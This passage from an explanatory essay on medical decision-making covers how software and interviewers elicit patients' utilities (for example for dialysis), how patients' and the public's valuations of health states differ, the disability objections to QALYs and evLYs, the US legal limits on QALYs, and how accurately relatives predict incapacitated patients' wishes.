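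The dialysis example in the first section compared four years on dialysis with 2.25 QALYs without it, so dialysis was better if its utility exceeded 0.5625. Suppose earlier patients' utilities for dialysis are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.90. The average is 0.60, so the program would recommend dialysis to a patient it had no information about. Patients whose true utility is below 0.5625 would lose by following that advice. The average loss across all patients is 0.23 QALYs, or about 12 weeks in full health.

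The program can now ask whether four years on dialysis would be better than some shorter time in full health. The value of the question depends on the time it names:

| Time in full health | Utility the question tests | Expected gain in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 years | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 2.25 years | 0.5625 | 0.23 |
| 3 years | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The best question tests the break-even point, and an accurate answer removes the whole expected loss. Chajewska and colleagues proved more generally that the most valuable question about an outcome always tests a utility at which two courses of action are equally good.

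A patient whose true utility is 0.57 will find that question difficult, but she would lose only 0.03 QALYs by answering it wrongly. A patient at 0.85 would lose 1.15 QALYs, but she will find the question easy. In the standard gamble and the time trade-off, by contrast, questioning continues until each person reaches her point of indifference, where answers are least reliable.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on a decision about prenatal testing, using utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. Their model had 108 possible outcomes. With a looser limit on expected loss, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss of utility was 0.01 to 0.04. With a stricter limit, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was at most 0.015.

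The program took the answers to these questions from the women's recorded utilities and never asked the women themselves. The test therefore shows how few accurate answers are enough, but not how accurately a patient would answer. Some individual losses were also much larger than the averages. The worst was 0.28 with the looser limit and 0.087 with the stricter one.

### When to stop

A limit on expected loss can fail patients whose values are unusual. Suppose 95% of patients rate dialysis at 0.70 and 5% rate it at 0.30. If a program recommends dialysis to everyone, each patient in the second group loses 1.05 QALYs, but the expected loss is only 0.05. A program with a limit of 0.06 would therefore recommend dialysis to everyone without asking any questions.

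Minimax regret avoids this by ignoring how common different values are. For each option, the program works out the most the patient could lose by taking it, given her answers so far. It recommends the option with the smallest such loss and stops asking questions when that loss is small enough. Wang and Boutilier used standard-gamble questions to reduce this worst-case loss in as few steps as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues) extended the approach to problems with many possible configurations.

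In the dialysis example, suppose the utility of life without dialysis is also uncertain and lies between 0.70 and 1.00. The largest possible loss from choosing dialysis is then (2.5 × the highest possible utility without it) − (4 × the lowest possible utility with it). Three answers are enough to bring that loss to zero:

| Her answer | Utility of dialysis | Utility without it | Largest loss with dialysis | Largest loss without it |
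|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Dialysis is above 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Life without it is below 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.13 | 1.85 |
| Dialysis is above 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0 | 1.85 |

The program can stop here because dialysis is the better choice even if its utility is 0.55 and the utility of life without it is 0.85. The patient's utility for life on dialysis could still be as low as 0.55 or as high as 0.90, which is precise enough for this decision but not for comparing her with another patient. Her answers may also become insufficient if the medical facts change. If her doctor lowers the forecast from four years on dialysis to three, the largest possible loss rises to 0.48, and the program must ask her more questions.

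Both methods as described so far look only one question ahead, which can be a mistake. Suppose dialysis has a utility of 0.56 or 0.64, and life without it 0.80 or 0.94, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning either utility alone never changes the advice. Learning both changes it in one case in four, when the utilities are 0.56 and 0.94, because dialysis then yields 2.24 QALYs and life without it yields 2.35. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) therefore treats the interview as a planning problem in which the program evaluates whole sequences of questions. The calculation is much harder, but it also allows the program to skip any question whose burden outweighs its benefit.

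### What another answer is worth

People make mistakes, so a program may need to ask more questions than these calculations imply. Return to the example in which only the utility of dialysis is uncertain. Suppose the patient answers the break-even question wrongly one time in five, whatever her true utility. The program puts the question to her in several different ways and follows the majority of her answers:

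| Versions asked | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected loss in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.23 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.04 |

The first question prevents about half the loss, and each later one prevents less. Still, going from three versions to five saves the average patient about ten days in full health and takes perhaps two minutes of her time.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) sets a far higher price on questions. In its basic model, a language model has to guess a user's yes-or-no preferences, and each question costs as much as one wrong guess. Since a blind guess is right half the time, a question pays for itself only if the answer also helps the model guess other preferences. That may be a sensible price when someone wants help with an email. In a decision about dialysis, even an expected loss of 0.001 QALYs is worth almost nine hours in full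 health. (The paper also tries other prices.)

The patient's time is therefore a poor reason to stop early when the stakes are this high. Better reasons are that she is getting tired, the questions upset her, or her answers are getting worse. Extra questions also won't help if she keeps making the same mistake. The table assumes errors are independent, but someone who reads a scale backwards may do so every time.

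### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used adaptive questioning with real people recruited from academic communities. Participants compared possible results for the whole US heart transplant system. The results differed on six goals, including years of life gained per donor and the distance that hearts travel. Each answer eliminated the goal weights that conflicted with it, and the program chose comparisons that would narrow down the rest.

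The 26 people who finished made 39.8 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Those who gave up stopped after 8.3 on average, and the researchers excluded them. The accuracy figures therefore describe only people willing to finish the task, and ill patients may be less willing.

Each participant then judged ten random pairs. The weights from their earlier answers correctly predicted 75.8% of these judgements, or 80.0% after Zilberstein and colleagues left out pairs that the participant said were too close. When they forgave errors in which the two scores differed by no more than 0.1, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

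Before the study, the researchers had used computer simulations to compare several ways of choosing questions. Random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 comparisons. One published method was about as quick as theirs when the answers were perfect, but their method's error was 30% lower when the answers were noisy. A method that permanently discards part of the range after each answer can't recover from a mistake, so it helps to treat each answer as correct only within a margin. In the dialysis example, a margin of 0.05 would turn "above 0.55" into "above 0.50" and "below 0.85" into "below 0.90". The largest possible loss would still be 0.25 after the third answer, so the program would need to ask at least one more question.

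For the group as a whole, a ranking would have given almost the same result as forty comparisons. The average weights, from highest to lowest, were 0.37, 0.28, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04. Applying the centroid formula to a ranking of six goals gives 0.41, 0.24, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, so no weight is off by more than 0.04. Individuals' weights varied much more. For survival on the waiting list, they averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

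### Letting a language model ask

A conversation lets a patient raise something that no form covers. She might say she dreads dialysis mainly because she would miss choir practice, and a language model could ask whether a different schedule would help.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether such explanations improve predictions. Thirteen participants had written reasons for some of their choices. The researchers gave those reasons and the participants' earlier answers to three language models, which predicted each participant's ten final judgements. The models were right 64.6% to 73.1% of the time, while the simple weighted formula was right 82.3% of the time. Giving the models the formula's weights as well raised the best result to 79.2%. That is four fewer correct predictions out of 130 than the formula made, too small a difference to establish which approach is better, but there was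 no sign that the written reasons helped.

Another approach is to let the language model conduct the conversation while a statistical model chooses what to ask. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari and Jabarian (2026) built such a system and tested it on choices between investment portfolios. It gave better recommendations in the first few exchanges than language models working alone. But the users were simulated too, and simulated investors have preferences from the start and don't get tired or confused, so the test left out most of what makes these interviews difficult.

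The best kind of question may also change as the conversation goes on. In a user study of recommendation systems reported in *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants picked the reply they would want from the system at different points. Early on, they mostly preferred questions about general features to questions about particular items, but no single approach suited every stage. A program for the dialysis patient might therefore begin by asking how much being at home matters to her, and later describe a typical week on each option. The study measured which questions people liked, and those may not produce the most accurate answers.

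Long conversations don't guarantee accuracy either. In the shopping tasks of *Beyond expert users* (2026), no language model recovered more than 54% of what the user wanted, even after using every available turn. When a user asked for a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 1980s, one model spent several turns checking how strict each requirement was instead of looking for films that met them.

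### The standard gamble that confused patients

A British trial in atrial fibrillation provides some of the best evidence on burden in a clinic. It was designed with three groups: one used a full computer program that included a standard gamble, one used a shorter version, and one received advice from doctors using paper guidelines. According to the ISRCTN registry entry, *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), the researchers discontinued the full-program group in October 2003.

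In *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues (2007) observed and interviewed 30 participants, all over 60, and found that the standard gamble was causing confusion and was unlikely to produce valid data on what patients valued. This is stronger evidence against the task than a complaint about its length, since it suggests that the extra effort added little or no accuracy. It doesn't show that every standard gamble fails; Robinson and colleagues had obtained utilities from 57 patients with the same condition.

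*A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reports the results for the two remaining groups, which had 109 patients in total. Immediately afterwards, those who used the shorter program felt slightly less conflicted about their decision, by 0.18 points on a scale that usually runs from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34). The effect on treatment was far larger. Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of the 16 who used the program started taking the drug, compared with 15 of the 16 whose doctors followed the guidelines.

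Thomson and colleagues point out that lower use of an effective drug may harm patients' health. It could also mean that the program helped people refuse a treatment they didn't want. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers had dropped the only group whose utilities they planned to measure. For a rough comparison, Protheroe and colleagues had earlier found that 31 (60%) of the 52 Avon patients with no warfarin prescription had utilities that favoured the drug. In the trial, 25% of patients started it after using the program and 94% after direct advice. The patients and their risks differed between the studies, so this only hints that both methods moved some people away from their own values.

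*Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* tested a tool that doctors and patients used together to discuss treatment during appointments. The tool improved several aspects of how they made the decision without lengthening appointments, and it did not significantly change which treatments patients received. But a tool that supports a conversation doesn't have to produce a utility, so this result provides little evidence about the burden of measuring one.

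Clinics could save the harder questions for patients whose treatment options are closely balanced. Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues note in *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention* (2025) that guidelines don't definitively recommend for or against anticoagulants when stroke risk is borderline. A patient's values are most likely to decide the treatment in those cases.

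### When the question shapes the answer

The methods in this section treat a patient's utility as a fixed quantity that can be measured by asking questions, with more or less error. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published evidence against that view in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with similar expected winnings, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people think about the odds when they choose a bet and about the prize when they price it. If so, people partly construct their preferences while answering.

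The dialysis patient could contradict herself in a similar way. She might refuse dialysis when her doctor describes the two options, then give it a utility of 0.60 in a time trade-off, which favours dialysis. Asking either question again would not resolve the conflict. Answers can also vary with the procedure used for a single task. Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that the result of a standard gamble depends on the order in which the interviewer varies the risk. An adaptive program picks the first number a patient sees, so it may influence the answers it then uses.

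In the German retest, most people were consistent about whether they would rather live in the worst state or be dead. Their answers can't depend entirely on the moment, so it would go too far to conclude that there is no judgement for the number to match. If different questions give a patient utilities for dialysis between 0.60 and 0.75, the advice is the same across that range. If the utilities fall between 0.50 and 0.70, the range includes the break-even point, and a program should report that it has no clear recommendation.

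Defenders of elicitation also argue that constructed preferences can be better or worse, and that deliberation improves them. Georgia Outlaw believed that dialysis would not lengthen her life. A preference she formed after learning the facts would have been a better basis for her care, even if it was new. A patient who sees that two of her answers conflict can think about which one to keep. *Beyond expert users* similarly argues that AI agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. It criticises confirmation questions because they only retrieve preferences the user already has.

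If deliberation does improve preferences, the earlier calculations underestimate the harm of asking fewer questions, because a program that stops after one answer may also deprive the patient of time to work out what she thinks. But a longer discussion gives the program or the interviewer more chances to steer her.

Researchers could test how serious that risk is by randomly assigning patients to start with a gamble, a time trade-off or a direct choice, letting them all discuss and revise their answers, and then comparing the groups' final utilities. If the utilities converged, deliberation would have removed the influence of the first question. Otherwise, a longer interview would have made patients more settled in views that depended partly on which question came first.

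## Whose judgement the number records

Rowen and colleagues took the values behind the UK's EQ-5D scores from members of the public, most of whom had probably never lived in the health states they valued. A patient who has been on dialysis for two years, a healthy person imagining it and a kidney doctor may each assign life on dialysis a different utility. If the differences are large, a decision rule's output depends on which of them the designers asked.

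### What doctors believe and what disabled people report

Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care*, surveyed US doctors between October 2019 and June 2020. They drew random samples from seven specialties, totalling 1,400 doctors. Of the 1,225 who were eligible, 714 took part, a weighted response rate of 61.0%. Asked how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability generally compares with that of people without disability, 82.4% of respondents said it was worse. The share was similar among doctors who had a significant disability or a relative with one (84.0%) and among the rest (81.7%).

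The 82.4% combines "a little worse" with "a lot worse", so we can't tell from it how low a utility these doctors would have given. The question also covered every kind of disability at once, and a doctor might answer differently about deafness and about serious mental illness. The survey did not test whether these beliefs affect treatment.

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. People's ratings, good or poor, depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on their relationships with others. Iezzoni and colleagues find the word "paradox" somewhat outdated because it implies that people without disabilities have the authority to define a good life.

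The two studies are consistent, because more than half of a group can have a good quality of life while the group's average is below other people's. Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman (2022), in *From the Eyeball Test to the Algorithm*, make the stronger claim that decades of research suggest people with significant disabilities have a quality of life similar to everyone else's. To support that claim, researchers must ask both groups the same questions, and the result depends on which questions they choose. A person who uses a wheelchair may be as satisfied with her life as her neighbour but score lower on the EQ-5D, which deducts points for being unable to walk.

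Clinicians and patients differ most about spinal cord injury. *Surrogate Wars* reports that 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe injury, while 92% of people with such an injury said they were. It credits both figures to Iezzoni and colleagues, whose article doesn't contain them. They probably come from a 1994 survey of emergency care providers by Gerhart and colleagues. The 92% leaves out patients who died, some of whom may have refused treatment, but that could hardly explain a gap of 74 percentage points.

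### Patients and the public on the same scale

A person can be glad to be alive with a utility of 0.3 or 0.9. Utilities are harder to compare because studies can differ in who answers and which health state they value. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that patients and members of the public can each value either their own health or a state that an interviewer describes to them.

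*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a meta-analysis, conducted with Stiggelbout, of 30 studies that gave patients and other people the same kind of valuation task. The others were mostly members of the public, but some were clinicians or relatives. The analysis left out studies that only scored patients' questionnaires with a public value set, since those contain no valuations by patients.

| Task | Estimates | Patients' values minus other people's |
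|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all studies | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, both groups value a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Time trade-off, patients value their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Rating scale | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Patients and other people thus largely agree when they value a written description of a health state. The gap is large, at 0.24, when patients value their own health instead, and that is enough to change many decisions. If the public put life on dialysis at 0.45 and patients put it at 0.69, the two figures would fall on opposite sides of the break-even point of 0.5625 in the first section. But the 0.24 is based on only three estimates, and the difference between valuing one's own health and valuing a description was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

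Clinicians' judgements were closer to patients' here than in the survey. On rating scales, clinicians and relatives (whom Peeters grouped together) did not differ significantly from patients, while the public's ratings were 0.07 lower. A doctor rating a specific health state may judge it much as patients do, even if she has a low opinion of life with a disability in general.

An earlier paper by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) reached the conclusion in its title, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. Peeters attributes the disagreement partly to newer studies and to the earlier team having counted several results from the same people.

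Studies of single conditions vary too. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* concerns a questionnaire for people with impaired mobility. It found that the UK public's values were on average 0.039 lower than those of people with the impairment, and that the gaps were largest for severe states. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* found that the public gave lower utilities than survivors did, but it cites another study in which the public gave higher utilities than patients with colorectal or breast cancer did. Adding a fixed amount to the public's values therefore won't convert them into patients' values.

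### Why the answers differ

Adaptation is the best-known explanation. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of the arguments in 82 articles, quotes several kinds of adaptation that the philosopher Paul Menzel and colleagues separated in 2002. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair aerobics, get better at using the abilities she still has, or come to care about different things. She may also lower her expectations, deny how poor her health is, or forget what full health was like.

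If a patient has acquired new skills and activities, her life really has improved, and a healthy person who leaves this out when valuing her condition makes a factual mistake about the future. That favours using patients' values, but those values can change with time since onset. Suppose someone who loses her sight would rate her first year of blindness at 0.40 and every later year at 0.75 (invented figures). Over ten years she gets 0.40 + (9 × 0.75) = 7.15 QALYs, an average of 0.715 a year. If another illness means she will live only one year after losing her sight, the right figure is 0.40, and a survey of people who have been blind for decades would overstate it.

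Adaptation through lowered expectations is harder to assess. Defenders of public values compare patients who adapt this way to a contented slave, whose satisfaction doesn't show that slavery is good for him. A hedonist could reply that the patient's pleasure is real however she came by it, while an objective list theorist would still say that losing abilities has made her life worse. Researchers can measure how much people adapt, but those measurements can't settle which kinds of adaptation ought to count.

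The second explanation is that healthy people focus on what the condition takes away. Asked about paraplegia, they think of not walking and of the first terrible weeks, and overlook the friends, work and music that would remain. This is an error when the question is about living with paraplegia for ten years. An interviewer could correct some of it by describing an ordinary week several years after the injury, so the error doesn't show that only patients can answer.

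Illness can also change what people mean by the numbers. A patient's 80 out of 100 may mean "good for someone with my condition". If so, neither group has made a mistake, but their ratings are on different scales, and choosing one group over the other wouldn't make them comparable.

Peeters suggests loss aversion as a fourth explanation. In the earlier time trade-off example, a person whose considered value for her state was 0.70 answered 0.82 because she counted each lost year of life twice. A healthy person compares both options with the ten healthy years she expects, so both look like losses, the doubling cancels out, and she answers 0.70. The two agree about the state, but their answers differ by 0.12, half the gap Peeters found when patients valued their own health. To the extent that loss aversion explains the gap, the patients' number is too high.

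Whether patients and the public agree seems to depend on the task they are given. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, had patients and healthy people judge 17 EQ-5D states. The groups hardly differed when they ranked or rated the states, but they differed widely in the time trade-off, which asks how much life a person would give up for better health. Krabbe and colleagues conclude that patients' judgements are similar to the public's when researchers use a sound method. That conclusion is too strong for QALYs, because neither ranking nor rating measures how much life people would give up.

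People can also miss differences between health states that are far from their own. A healthy person may think paralysis of one side of the body is about as bad whether or not the patient can speak, while a patient with the paralysis knows how much being able to speak is worth. Public values may therefore understate how much small improvements help severely disabled people, and patients' values may understate the differences between states near full health.

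### Public money and patients' knowledge

Countries differ on whose values they use. NICE uses the public's values for described states. TLV, the Swedish agency that decides on drug subsidies, prefers values from people who are in the condition, according to guidance quoted by Helgesson and colleagues. Questionnaires for single conditions also differ. *A scoping review to create a framework* counts 25 with values from the public and 13 with values from patients.

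The most common argument for public values is that the public pays for the care. Helgesson and colleagues reply that this confuses two questions. Taxpayers may be entitled to decide how much of the budget should go to a cure for blindness, but that doesn't make them the best judges of what blindness is like, and they can set the budget while relying on someone else's judgement of that.

A better version of the argument treats public health care as insurance. People choose a policy before they know which illness they will get, so their preferences at that stage should decide what it covers. But someone choosing insurance would want to know what life with each illness is like, and would learn that from patients. Helgesson and colleagues found that writers on both sides appeal to this kind of choice.

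Defenders of public values also say that patients have a stake in the result and might exaggerate how bad their condition is to get treatment funded. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients often give higher values than the public, which makes treatments that improve their health look less worthwhile. That is a good reply for those treatments but a poor one for treatments that extend life, where a higher value helps the patients' case. Suppose the public puts a disability at 0.60 and the people who have it put it at 0.84:

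| Effect of treatment | QALYs with the public's value | QALYs with patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of life with the disability | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Ten years in full health instead of ten with the disability | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Some writers argue for patients' values because they protect patients, and others argue for public values for the same reason. Each group is right about one row of the table. Helgesson and colleagues point out that neither row shows which value is accurate.

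Helgesson and colleagues tentatively favour patients' judgements on grounds of accuracy, because patients know more about the state. But each patient can report from experience on only one current state, and a study of one illness rarely covers enough states to value a whole questionnaire. This is a problem for policy, whereas software that advises one patient can ask her directly. Even so, a person facing an operation may never have lived in the state it would leave her in. She then has to imagine it, as the public does, and accounts from people who have lived with the result can help her imagine it better.

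### An algorithm trained on sighted people

Binkley and colleagues examine what surgeons call the eyeball test, in which a surgeon looks at a patient and quickly judges whether she could withstand an operation. They argue that the surgeon can't help guessing at her quality of life too. The surgeon may decide that a disabled patient has too little to gain, or that an operation would leave a patient too disabled to be worth saving, and may then never mention that surgery was possible. Their example is a tumour at the base of the skull that surgeons could remove only by taking one or both eyes. Surgeons have long been wary of such operations, partly because they assume that blindness lowers quality of life.

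Binkley and colleagues think algorithms could give patients better predictions. But they warn that an algorithm trained on data from fully sighted people, most of whom consider losing their sight unacceptable, would reproduce the bias it was supposed to remove.

Suppose the operation would let a patient live five more years, but without sight, and that without it she would live three years with sight at a utility of 0.85, or 2.55 QALYs. If sighted people rate blindness at 0.45, the operation yields 2.25 QALYs and the algorithm advises against it. With the invented values for a person who adapts, 0.40 in the first year and 0.75 after that, the operation yields 3.40 QALYs and the algorithm recommends it. Developers wouldn't find this problem by testing the algorithm on other sighted people, as they usually do, because it would predict those people's answers well.

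Binkley and colleagues recommend training data from people who differ in disability, physical function and perceived quality of life. That removes one bias, but a model trained only on blind people who are content could overestimate the quality of life of a patient who would not be. They also describe Dax Cowart, whose doctors treated his severe burns against his will in the 1970s although he was competent to refuse. He believed death would be better than the life he would have if he survived. Cowart later became a lawyer and still maintained that his doctors should have let him refuse. A high average quality-of-life rating from burn survivors would have been useful to him, but it would not have justified overruling him.

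For this reason, Binkley and colleagues want to use both the patient's own valuation of the outcome and the best evidence about how people in that condition live. The evidence can correct a mistaken forecast, but the patient decides what the outcome is worth to her. When she can't speak for herself, someone has to predict what she would say, and even close relatives often get it wrong.

### When ten years count as six

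Critics of the QALY also object that it discriminates against disabled people, which follows directly from the formula. Suppose two people catch the same pneumonia and the same drug would give each ten more years. One is otherwise in full health, while the other has a disability that lowers her utility to 0.6.

- Without the disability: 10 × 1.0 = 10 QALYs
- With the disability: 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs

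The drug works equally well for both patients, but the first gets it under a rule that ranks patients by QALYs gained. The disabled patient would need to gain 16.7 years (10 ÷ 0.6) to rank equally. Disability advocates had a similar concern early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when some states' plans for rationing ventilators and intensive care explicitly excluded people with certain disabilities. Iezzoni and colleagues recount that the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned in March 2020 against denying care on the basis of "assessments of quality of life".

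Using patients' own values makes the problem smaller. At a utility of 0.84, the disabled patient gains 8.4 QALYs, so the gap falls from 4 to 1.6, but it closes only if her utility is 1. Setting it at 1 regardless of her own rating would create another problem, because a treatment that cured the disability would then gain no QALYs.

The objection is weaker when an agency evaluates a drug for everyone with pneumonia. Disabled patients lower the average gain slightly, and all patients get the drug or none do. The objection is strongest when nearly everyone with a disease is disabled by it, as with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. If a drug costs $400,000 and adds ten years, the cost per QALY is $40,000 at a utility of 1 and $66,667 at 0.6. An agency with a limit of $50,000 per QALY would pay for the drug only if the people whose lives it extended weren't disabled.

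Defenders answer that the 0.6 describes a state of health and does not measure the person's worth. They can add that a low utility helps disabled people whenever a treatment relieves the disability, as the second row of the earlier table shows. Both points are true, but they don't help the patient with pneumonia, whose treatment leaves her disability unchanged.

### The equal value of life years

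The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses the value of drugs, developed a measure to deal with this objection. The equal value of life years, or evLY, gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, 0.851, which is the average utility of the US population. Improvements in quality during the years a patient would have lived anyway count as they do in the QALY:

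evLYs gained = (0.851 × years added) + QALYs gained in the years she would have lived anyway

The two patients with pneumonia now gain 8.51 each. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, included the measure in a 2022 list of alternatives to the QALY.

This equality hides differences in quality of life between treatments. Suppose two drugs each add five years, one at a utility of 0.8 and the other, because of severe side effects, at 0.5. The first yields 4.0 QALYs and the second 2.5, but both yield 4.26 evLYs. A patient choosing between them would want to know about the difference. For treatments that don't extend life, the evLY is the same as the QALY, so if the public's low value for blindness is wrong, the error affects both measures.

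The total can also depend on the order in which an agency evaluates treatments. Suppose one drug adds ten years at a utility of 0.6, which counts as 8.51 evLYs. Once patients are taking it, those ten years are treated as years they would have lived anyway. A second drug that raises their utility from 0.6 to 0.9 then adds 10 × 0.3 = 3, for a total of 11.51, which is more than ten years in full health. If the agency evaluated the two drugs together, it would credit them with only 8.51. In QALYs, the total is 9 either way.

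The institute presents evLYs alongside QALYs, and readers can infer from a large difference between them that a drug adds years of life in poor health. But an automated rule needs one number to rank by, so its designers have to decide whether added years should count equally or whether side effects in those years should count.

### Limits in US law

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was the first law to restrict the QALY, through section 1182(e) of the Social Security Act. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America quotes the section in a comment letter to HHS (AAFA, 2023). The section bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the 2010 Act set up to fund comparisons of treatments, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for what care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the Secretary of HHS from using such a threshold to decide coverage, reimbursement or incentive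 programmes in Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. Both bans also cover similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. The bans don't bind private insurers, and because they apply to thresholds, researchers may still calculate QALYs.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs. In these negotiations, the Secretary of Health and Human Services may use research comparing treatments, but not in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

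The third limit affects hospitals most. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and HHS's *Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 Final Rule* (2024) updated the duties of those that HHS funds. The provision on QALYs is section 84.57, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024). It bars these organisations from denying disabled people care, or giving them a worse chance of getting it, by using a method that values added years of life less because of a disability.

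The first two limits are in statutes, which an agency can't withdraw. The status of the 2024 rule in late 2026 is less certain. Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn it in September 2024. Section 84.57 was in force in April 2025, and the Code of Federal Regulations still contained neighbouring sections of the same rule on 10 February 2026. Anyone relying on the provision would need to check the current text.

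Section 84.57 covers only life extension, so it doesn't address a measure that undervalues an improvement in a disabled person's quality of life. AAFA points out that the Affordable Care Act's ban has no such restriction. Some disabled patients want the government to assess drugs more closely. David Mitchell, a cancer patient who heads a group campaigning for lower drug prices, told HHS in *Comments To The Office for Civil Rights, Health and Human Services* (Mitchell, 2023) that the US has no generally accepted way to establish how effective a drug is, and that a drug's value to patients is the most important factor in setting a fair price.

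If a hospital funded by HHS used software that ranked the two pneumonia patients by QALYs, that use would appear to fall squarely under section 84.57. The ban covers contracts and licences, so buying the software from a company wouldn't avoid it. Advising one patient based on her own utilities looks different, because even if she rates her added years at 0.6, the calculation doesn't deny her anything as long as she remains free to choose the treatment. Using the same calculation to decide whether to offer her the treatment at all would be much harder to defend.

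## Predicting the answer of a person who is not asked

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors usually ask a relative to answer for her as a proxy. In many countries the proxy must try to give the answer the patient would have given, a standard called substituted judgement. Some ethicists want to use a statistical model to help or replace the proxy.

### How often relatives are right

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether her relative chose correctly, researchers describe imagined emergencies to people who can still answer and ask their relatives to predict the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their earlier review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. The relatives were right about 68% of the time. Those whom patients had picked themselves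 were no more accurate than the next of kin.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of predictions about the treatment a person would want after losing mental capacity. The accuracy of these predictions ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 235 pairs, relatives made more mistakes when the two people's quality-of-life ratings differed.

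These percentages mean little without knowing how often patients give the more common answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. Relatives agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ran from only 0.18 down to −0.02. In three of the four scenarios, someone who had never met the patients could have beaten the relatives by always predicting the more common answer:

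| Choice offered | Relatives correct | More common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Discussing end-of-life care beforehand doesn't always help relatives predict what the patient wants. In one study of 300 pairs that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, relatives were more accurate if the patient had discussed it with them in detail. A study of 2,750 pairs found that discussion made relatives less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong. Some relatives may also know what the patient wants and still answer differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.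 The paper suggests that some errors come from differences in attitude to risk.

The patient's answer can change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of end-of-life preferences were stable over time. Suppose a relative correctly predicts a patient's yes-or-no answer today 68% of the time, and the patient would give the same answer later 70% of the time. If the relative's accuracy is independent of whether the patient's answer changes, the prediction matches the later answer in (0.68 × 0.70) + (0.32 × 0.30) = 57% of cases. A perfect prediction of today's answer would match the later one in only 70% of cases.

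*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes the case of Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant and later accepted one. At 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. A perfect prediction of her first answer would have counted against the operation.

### From a survey to a probability

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a single rule applied to every patient could predict patients' choices as well as relatives could. Polls suggested that most Americans would want life-saving treatment only if they might afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule therefore predicted that patients would accept treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of having these abilities afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it.

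The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Many scenarios gave no probability, so the researchers applied the rule according to whether the wording was hopeful or gloomy. The scenarios were also easier than average, since relatives scored ten percentage points higher on them than in the full review. Even so, the result counts against the idea that relatives' personal knowledge makes them accurate.

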